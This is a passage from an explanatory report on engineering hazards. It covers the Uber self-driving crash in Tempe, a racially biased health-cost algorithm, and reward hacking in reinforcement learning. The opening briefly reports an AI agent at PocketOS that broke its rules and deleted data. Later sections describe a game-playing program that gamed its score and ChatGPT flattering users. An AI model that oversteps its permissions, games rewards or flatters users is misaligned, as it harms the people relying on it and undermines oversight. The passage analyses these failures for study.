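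The agent did fail at PocketOS, but repairing it would not have removed the hazard. An agent that followed its rules would have prevented this deletion, but there would still have been a token that could delete everything, an interface that would do so immediately, and backups that would disappear along with the data. A faulty script or a tired engineer could have caused the same outage. The forum user who worried about wiping the wrong volume was thinking of a human mistake, and the customer who lost a live volume in May 2026 did not mention an agent.

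## The Uber test car in Tempe and the standard for hazards without malfunction

In the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, the human operator broke the rules, whereas at PocketOS the software did. The car's software behaved as its designers had specified. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018 when the test car hit her at 39 mph. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with an automated driving system made by a division of Uber. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary.

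Two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, wrote in its *Preliminary Report* that the whole self-driving system had been working normally, with "no faults or diagnostic messages". This is weak evidence by itself, because a system can report only the faults it was designed to check for. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is stronger evidence because it traces what the car did in the last seconds before the collision to rules in its design.

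### The last six seconds

Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and a goal typical of its class. For example, the software usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", so it treated that object as standing still. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history and started a new one.

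| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Standing still and moving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
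| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with no room to steer around; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software never predicted that Herzberg would enter the car's lane. She was walking steadily toward it, but the software kept deleting the earlier positions that would have shown this. Even when its classification of her stayed the same long enough to begin a new history of her positions, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually do.

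### The second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity) or by increasing its braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but got no warning that it had begun.

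The car was already slowing a little for a planned right turn, so its speed fell from 43.2 to 40.5 mph during the one-second suppression. At the average speed of 41.85 mph, or 61.4 feet per second, it travelled about 61 feet (19 metres) of the roughly 73 feet that had separated it from Herzberg.

After that second, the software was allowed to brake at its limit only if that would prevent the collision. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. By then braking could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alarm a fifth of a second before the car hit her.

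At 1.2 seconds before impact, the crash was unavoidable only within the braking limit that Uber had set. Stopping from speed *v* within distance *d* takes a deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. Here *v* was 19.3 metres per second and *d* was about 22.3 metres, which gives 8.4 m/s², or 0.85 g. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, so immediate full braking could just about have stopped it in time, although brakes take a moment to reach full force.

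With only the one-second delay removed, the same kind of calculation still gives an impact speed of just over 30 mph, because the software limited how quickly braking could increase. Uber later raised that limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. With that change as well, the figure falls to a little over 20 mph. In both cases, the slower car would also have given Herzberg slightly more time to cross.

### Why Uber made these choices

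Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because of false alarms, in which the software detects a nonexistent danger and the car makes an unnecessary extreme manoeuvre. Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist in Bielefeld, took this concern seriously in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019), a mailing-list post about press coverage of the investigation. He pointed out that a car that brakes where a human would not is likely to get hit from behind. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed needless braking. Uber removed the suppression after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

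The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Ladkin thought there were good reasons to turn off one of two duplicate safety systems, since engineers who leave both running have to analyse every way they might interact. But he added that the remaining system will surely handle some situations worse than the one switched off.

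Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road in Tempe. Its own emergency braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The system began to brake 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised an emergency, so much of the difference in outcome came from what each system did next. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, the British firm Thatcham Research got similar results on a test track, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it. By December 2018, Uber had resolved the conflict between the two systems by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system's commands should take priority, and this could have been done before the crash.

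It is less clear why the software made so little provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's detailed account, it could recognise pedestrians there but did not give them a goal of crossing the road, so it could predict a crossing only if it classified them correctly for long enough to measure their movement. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported more broadly that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB does not explain why the software gave these pedestrians no crossing goal. Uber knew that people cross in such places, because it used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for them, and operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians. In effect, the company relied on the operator to deal with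 this danger.

### Does an inattentive operator count as a failed part?

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

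The operator's phone was streaming a television show during the whole trip, and she was looking down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and back up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. Uber had trained the operator and forbidden phone use, so by any ordinary standard a human part of the system failed.

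But Uber had specified a task that people cannot do reliably. The NTSB reviewed research on how well people watch an automated system for failures and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task" and get worse as failures become rarer. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Even a conscientious operator had to look away sometimes, because Uber wanted operators to record unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard. A glance of two or three seconds at the wrong moment could have used up most of the time available.

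Until autumn 2017 each car carried a second employee, who recorded events and could have noticed a hazard or a colleague on the phone. Uber switched to one operator after introducing the tablet, partly to run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings.

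If an engineer installs a part with a known tendency to fail, removes its backup and seldom inspects it, the resulting failure is a design error as well as a component failure. Replacing this operator would not have removed the hazard, since other operators had done the same thing. Uber should have asked what would happen if the operator looked away for five seconds. The car might drive into a pedestrian without braking, and its first warning would come too late for anyone to act on.

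### Triggering conditions and foreseeable misuse

The car industry already had a standard, ISO 26262, for electronic parts that malfunction. It deals with faults that make a car depart from its intended behaviour, on the assumption that the intended behaviour is safe. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published ISO 21448 as a complement. It covers cars whose intended behaviour is itself dangerous in some situations. Its aim, called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), is that there should be no unreasonable risk from hazards that arise from a functional insufficiency.

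Functional insufficiencies are of two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the designers' requirements, such as an incomplete rule for how much distance to keep from the car in front. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either can remain harmless for years until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance on the road, activates it and starts a dangerous reaction. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The system's poor accuracy is the insufficiency, and whatever made that sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition.

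The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which it divides into direct and indirect. Direct misuse can be a triggering condition for dangerous behaviour, as when a driver uses a system meant for highways in a city and the car ignores a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes dangerous behaviour harder to control. For example, a driver who falls asleep when they should be monitoring the car does not cause it to make a mistake, but cannot correct the car if it makes one.

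Under ISO's definitions, a system's inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable indirect misuse also results from a functional insufficiency. This largely answers the question about the operator. She misused the system, but the design was also defective because the car had no way to respond when she looked away.

ISO 21448 does not apply to deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, which it calls feature abuse. It makes more sense to treat watching television at the wheel as misuse, which the standard covers, because Uber had caught many operators on their phones and the NTSB regarded such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation. A lawyer for Uber could still argue that it was abuse.

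In the standard's terms, the crash looks like this:

| Term | In Tempe |
|---|---|
| Insufficiency of specification | Pedestrians away from crosswalks had no goal of crossing; a new classification erased the tracking history; the car did not brake hard just to soften an impact |
| Performance insufficiency | The software could not settle on what Herzberg was |
| Triggering condition | A person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk |
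| Hazardous behaviour | The car kept going toward her without braking for her |
| Indirect misuse | The operator was looking at her phone |
| Further insufficiency | Nothing in the car detected that she had looked away and warned her |

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the standard's definitions are circular: hazardous behaviour comes from functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, but both of those are defined in terms of hazardous behaviour. This is more of a problem when engineers try to calculate a risk, because they have to decide what to count, than when they are only looking for dangers.

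### The four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Developers confirm that the car handles these | Developers assess the risk and change the design until it is acceptable |
| **Unknown** | No harm follows, but nobody has checked | Developers search for these and estimate how much risk remains |

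Testing is meant to shrink the unknown hazardous area. Engineers drive test cars for long distances, vary the conditions in simulations at random or systematically, and study accident records. When they find a new hazardous scenario, they can improve a sensor, change a rule or restrict where the car may drive, so that the scenario becomes harmless or rare enough. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer has to keep monitoring it for scenarios that everyone missed. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, note that the size of each area represents the number of scenarios and not their risk, so one common scenario with severe consequences can matter more than a thousand rare and minor ones.

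Developers cannot list the scenarios they have not found, so they have to argue statistically that few dangerous ones are left, which takes a great deal of driving. If a fleet completes *n* independent trips without a fatal crash, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per trip, at 95% confidence. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times before one of them killed someone there. Even if those trips had been independent, with unchanged software and no help from operators, Uber could only have concluded that the rate of fatal crashes was below about one per 17,000 trips, or 190,000 miles. American drivers average a little more than one fatality per 100 million miles.

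ISO 21448 does not specify how much evidence is enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of ways to produce test scenarios, found that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but sets no thresholds for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios.

Statistics about unknown scenarios have little bearing on the Tempe crash. Uber already knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks, so this was a known scenario. The company may not have known that a person pushing a bicycle could make the classification change repeatedly. Ladkin thought that any decent process for identifying hazards would have found both the missing category of pedestrian and the lost tracking history. He was writing with hindsight, but a reviewer could have found the second flaw in the design, without any driving, by asking what the car does about a moving object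 that it cannot identify.

### Would the standard have prevented the crash?

Uber could not have followed ISO 21448 in March 2018, because even the standard's forerunner, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), came out ten months after the crash. The full standard applies to systems in series-production vehicles, so it would not have formally covered a developmental test car either. A company can still use the same analysis on its test cars, but the standard gives limited guidance on how to do so.

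Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, criticise the standard for recommending that engineers analyse a system's architecture for insufficiencies without giving a concrete method. They also find that it lacks the concepts to describe errors that are dangerous only in sequence. A car that misses an obstacle in one camera frame can brake slightly harder a moment later, but it will hit the obstacle if it misses it in every frame. Herzberg's death fits this criticism. Classifying her as a vehicle for a few tenths of a second would have done little harm if the classification had then settled. The danger came from the repeated changes, together with a rule that erased her tracking history at each one, and a test that scored each classification separately could have missed it.

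Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose working backwards from a dangerous behaviour of the car, such as failing to brake, to the patterns of errors in each component that would produce it. Another option is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) used STPA to look for triggering conditions and found 103 loss scenarios, of which 55 could involve such a condition. The scenarios it filtered out were mainly ordinary faults in control units and communication networks.

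### AI in road vehicles and the position in 2026

ISO 21448 covers machine learning but does not set out a development process specific to it. In December 2024, ISO published a specification for AI in cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI components, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains.

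The new specification, ISO/PAS 8800, sets out a safety lifecycle for AI. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends that developers derive safety requirements for an AI component from several sources, including a definition of the inputs the component has to handle and any insufficiencies that appear in operation. For Uber's classifier, that definition should have included people walking with bicycles, and the developers would then have had to check whether their data contained enough examples of them. But *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) finds that ISO/PAS 8800 specifies what developers must achieve but not how to verify that they have achieved it, the same weakness that critics found in ISO 21448.

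ISO is now revising both documents. Work on a second edition of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. It reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. ISO had marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision that February. The 2022 version of ISO 21448 remains in force until the new edition appears. It covers remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions, so it is relevant to dangers like the Waymo blackout. The scope listed for the new draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is still limited to series-production vehicles, which excludes test cars like the one in Tempe.

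## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A hospital program with the wrong target can harm thousands of patients without causing a single event, like the Uber crash, that investigators could work backwards from. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues described such a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science* in October 2019. They studied a commercial program that American health systems and insurers used to find patients who needed extra help. The Minneapolis Star Tribune, in an article that Government Technology carried as *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, identified the program as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's Optum division.

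Impact Pro gave each patient a risk score. By industry estimates, programs like it scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Health systems used the scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Care management is expensive, so hospitals want to offer it to the patients who would benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest needs.

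The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. If patients scored above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically selected them for its care programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and his colleagues had this one's inputs, scores and training target, along with medical records showing how ill each patient turned out to be.

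### Equal scores and unequal illness

The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than white patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia. Based on earlier medical research, the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

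The program did not use race. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict how much the patient's care would cost the next year. The quantity a model learns to predict is called its label. Hospitals wanted to know how much care patients needed, and the program's label, spending, was a proxy for that.

Sicker people cost more on average, but the health system spent $1,801 less per patient each year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer specialist visits and operations, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues mention barriers to care that insurance does not remove, such as transport, work, child care, mistrust and doctors' biases. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients with a Black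 doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

### An accurate prediction and an unfair ranking

Suppose a care programme has one open place and two candidates. Anna has four chronic conditions, each costing $4,000 a year to treat. Ben has five, but he lives far from the clinic and can't easily leave work, so he gets less treatment, and his care costs $3,000 a year for each condition.

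| Patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Rank by score | Rank by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | $16,000 | $16,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | $15,000 | $15,000 | 2 | 1 |

The model predicts both patients' costs exactly, and the place goes to Anna, the healthier patient. Ben would need six conditions to outrank her. A better model or more data would not help him, because the prediction error is already zero. A dedicated nurse might be able to fix the missed appointments that keep his costs down.

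In general, if the health system spends *k* dollars per condition on members of a group, a member with a predicted cost of *R* has *R*/*k* conditions. Two groups with different values of *k* will therefore differ in illness at every score. In the example, patients like Ben have a third more conditions than patients like Anna with the same score (4,000/3,000 = 1.33). Real spending is less regular, but the 26.3% gap arises the same way.

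### Why accuracy tests missed it

A common test of a risk score is calibration, which asks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. For an outcome *Y* and a score *R*, the tester checks whether

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white].

The program passed the test when the outcome *Y* was cost, but failed when it was the number of chronic conditions. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the costs were $35,541 and $34,059.

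Developers normally test a model on data that was not used to train it, but with the same label. This can show whether the model has learned to predict the label, but not whether the label was a good choice. The Society of Actuaries also used cost as the standard in 2016, when it evaluated the accuracy of ten widely used programs, including this one, by how well they predicted it.

A simple count of who got into the programme would also have been misleading. Black patients had an average of 1.9 chronic conditions, against 1.2 for white patients, so their scores should have been higher than they were. But their average score was already slightly higher than that of white patients, and they made up 17.7% of those selected automatically, compared with about 12% of the sample. An auditor looking for under-representation might therefore have concluded that the programme favoured them.

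### What a different target would change

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate the effect on admissions. They took a white patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

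*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that changing the program's target to a measure of illness would have produced this increase. That overstates what a new target can do, because the simulation relied on each patient's actual illnesses, which a model has to predict. The researchers tested new targets separately, by training three models in the same way with different labels. These are the results for the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

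| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, and the model still identified many of the most expensive patients. The three models had fairly similar predictive performance, so a developer who looked only at that would have missed this difference.

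Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and could have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health among them would have given 26.9%.

### Who could have made the comparison

The comparison needs little data. Middlebury's *Replication Study*, a programming exercise, has students redraw the study's main graph and singles out four important columns: the risk score, race, the number of chronic illnesses and cost. A hospital that used the program had all four in its records. Before relying on the program, it could have scored past patients and checked how ill they became.

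Optum could have run this analysis itself. After the researchers contacted the company, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Developers commonly remove race from a model's inputs, which may seem fair, but they need it in the test data to detect such a gap.

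Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, which was another reason to check whether cost was a fair measure of illness. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, pairs the study with a *Nature* comment by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, who recommend mapping what causes what in the data. If nobody has recorded access to care, they write, a developer who wants to predict need must work out how access affects costs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* later included a question for developers: "Is the prediction target an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs?" A developer could easily answer yes without checking. Asking whether two patients with the same score are equally ill would be more demanding, because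 somebody would have to look at the records to answer.

### The maker's response and the case for predicting cost

Optum worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They kept the same inputs and training process. The excess of 48,772 conditions fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped to bring such improvements into a future version of the product.

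The company was more defensive in public. UnitedHealth said the study had confirmed that its model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". According to a *Nature* news article in the AI Incident Database, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", arguing that hospitals should also consider other factors, most importantly the doctor's expertise. The enrolment figures give little support to this defence, at least for the hospital in the study.

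UnitedHealth's first point is correct but incomplete. Cost is the right target for some purposes, since an insurer has to know how much its members' care will cost. *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (Rode and Leida, 2020), by two staff of the consulting firm Milliman, lists several programmes that use risk scores to set payments, including Medicaid managed care and Medicare Advantage. A model that predicted illness well but spending badly would be poorly suited to setting those payments.

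Cost is also a reasonable target for care management, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge, because hospitals run these programmes partly to save money. But they point out that care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, while it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about money would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs selected about 50% more Black patients than the one trained on total cost.

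Training on cost does not always produce a gap of this size. Rode and Leida made the same comparison for two of Milliman's own cost models, using Medicare data with race labels. In an age-matched sample, Black patients in the top 3% of scores for one model had 21.5 chronic conditions and white patients had 21.7. Rode and Leida suggest that the gap is small partly because the models do not use a patient's past costs as an input. Milliman sells these models, and its test counted only illnesses that appeared in insurance claims. Rode and Leida acknowledge that Black patients may be more likely to have undiagnosed conditions, which the test would have missed. The same problem affects any model trained to predict recorded illness, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis.

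### Research and regulation since 2019

Later research has mostly supported the explanation. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) compared two simple models that were identical except that one was trained on cost and the other on the number of conditions. Training on conditions substantially reduced the gap. The difference between the two models was 0.47 conditions, in a population averaging 1.35. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisited the case and found that the choice of inputs matters as well as the label, which fits Milliman's experience.

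Developers may also be able to catch a bad label earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presented a method in 2025 that identified the least biased of the three labels using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. However, the test used a case where the least biased label was already known, and someone still has to propose the alternative labels.

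Whether Impact Pro was legal is less settled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls it lawful and says it had broken no regulator's rule. But in October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth that such results were "unlawful in New York", whether intentional or not, as quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They demanded that the company show the program was not discriminatory or stop using it.

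A 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act requires covered organisations to take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use AI and other decision tools in care, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. A court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but only where they concerned gender identity. The rest remains in force, according to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026).

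In July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services ended liability for disparate impact under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act (HHS, 2026). LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that the old rules had covered discriminatory effects as well as discriminatory purposes. A program that ignores race but still disadvantages Black patients is a typical example of such an effect. Hospitals must still look for discrimination in their tools, but it is now less clear how the federal government would respond to an unintended disparity.

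The government is also withdrawing a disclosure requirement. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes how, since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool the software offers, including its intended use, known risks and validation. They have also had to apply risk management to these tools. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule published in October, removes both duties, and most of its changes take effect at the end of December 2026. These disclosures could help a hospital notice that a tool it uses to measure need was validated only against cost. They would not have been enough by themselves in this case, because the Society of Actuaries had publicly evaluated the program as a predictor of cost three years before anyone published the comparison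 with illness.

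## Programs that earn reward without doing the task

The hospital program in the previous section only predicted its proxy and could not make anyone's care more expensive. Other AI systems act on their surroundings. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, a program receives a numerical reward for what it does and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Such a program can therefore raise its proxy in ways its developers never considered.

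The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game and one of the video games that OpenAI was training programs to play in 2016. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But as Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explained in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game gave points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, and put the game into an internal benchmark for racing.

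The program found a lagoon where it could steer in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the program still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explained the result in terms of reward shaping, which means giving a learner some reward on the way to a goal as well as at the end. Shaping speeds up learning, but it can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based". Roughly, this means each position has a progress value, and the reward for a move is the change in that value. Under this scheme, a boat that gains 10 points by moving forward loses 10 when it moves back, so a full circle earns nothing. CoastRunners instead gave the boat points for the same targets on every lap.

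OpenAI suggested having the program imitate human players, asking people to rate its performance, or training it on many racing games so that it learned what such games usually reward. It warned that these remedies have problems of their own. Human ratings, for instance, are also a proxy, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when ChatGPT began to flatter users after an update.

### How more optimisation can make things worse

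Let *U* be the true objective, which measures everything people care about, and *P* the proxy. An optimiser changes the state of the world step by step to increase *P*, without using *U*. This would be harmless if *P* and *U* always rose together, but they can diverge even after rising together for a long time.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (*A*), engagement quality (*B*), content diversity (*C*) and community well-being (*D*), so *U* = *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the example represents with the constraint *A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100. The designers choose *P* = *A* + *B* because revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard to measure.

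Suppose the site starts with *A* = *B* = 1 and *C* = *D* = 7, and no quantity can fall below zero. The optimiser raises *A* and *B* equally, at the equal expense of *C* and *D*. (These starting values and this path are invented.)

| *A* and *B*, each | *C* and *D*, each | Proxy *P* | True value *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
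| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, diversity and well-being are plentiful, and giving up a little of them allows a larger increase in *A* and *B*. If *x* is the level of *A* and *B* and *y* the level of *C* and *D*, a small increase in *x* reduces *y* by *x*/*y* times as much. This ratio is one seventh in the first row of the table, one in the third, and seven in the fifth. The proxy improves with every row, so a developer who watched only *P* would see steady progress. A developer who also measured *U* but stopped at the third row would conclude that the proxy worked well.

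Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The first is that if optimisation settles at a final state, every quantity missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If a missing quantity were above its minimum, the optimiser could trade a little of it for more of something in the proxy, so optimisation would not have finished. The second is that if a missing quantity can fall far enough, optimisation eventually pushes *U* below any given level.

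These conclusions depend on strong assumptions. People must always prefer more of every quantity, and all the quantities must compete for the same limited resources. The optimiser must continue until it reaches the highest possible proxy value, and nobody may change the proxy before then. The second result also requires that ever-larger gains in one quantity cannot make up for ever-larger losses in another.

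Relaxing the assumptions weakens the results considerably. In the table, the floor at zero limits the damage, and *U* ends only 1.9 below where it started. An optimiser that stopped at the third row would have left everyone better off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better if they update the proxy at intervals, or if the reward can refer to the whole state of the world and so penalise side effects. Their model is best read as an argument against setting a target once and then optimising it hard for a long time.

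### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy at all. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and *J*(π) is the total reward one expects from following it. Two reward functions, 1 and 2, are hackable for a given environment and set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

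*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In words, there is some change of behaviour that the proxy counts as an improvement and the true reward counts as a deterioration.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer to have the two rooms cleaned. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but it can't increase its score in a way that leaves the owner worse off.

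A small change in the true values can make a safe proxy hackable. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy is safe because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen were really worth 3, the proxy would be hackable, because it would still score the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, even though they are worth only 2.5.

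The main theorem, which allows policies that act at random in any proportions, is more discouraging. With such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. The previously safe proxy for the attic and bedroom fails this test. A robot that cleans only the attic, on six days out of ten, scores 0.6 per day on the proxy and is worth 0.6 per day to the owner. A robot that cleans the attic on five days out of ten and the kitchen every day scores only 0.5 but is worth 1.5.

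Nearly every proxy in use is hackable by this standard, so the label is of limited use to an engineer assessing any one of them. A proxy counts as hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, however unlikely training is to find that change. Skalse and colleagues say that this strictness weakens their conclusion, and that a hackable proxy may be safe under limited optimisation.

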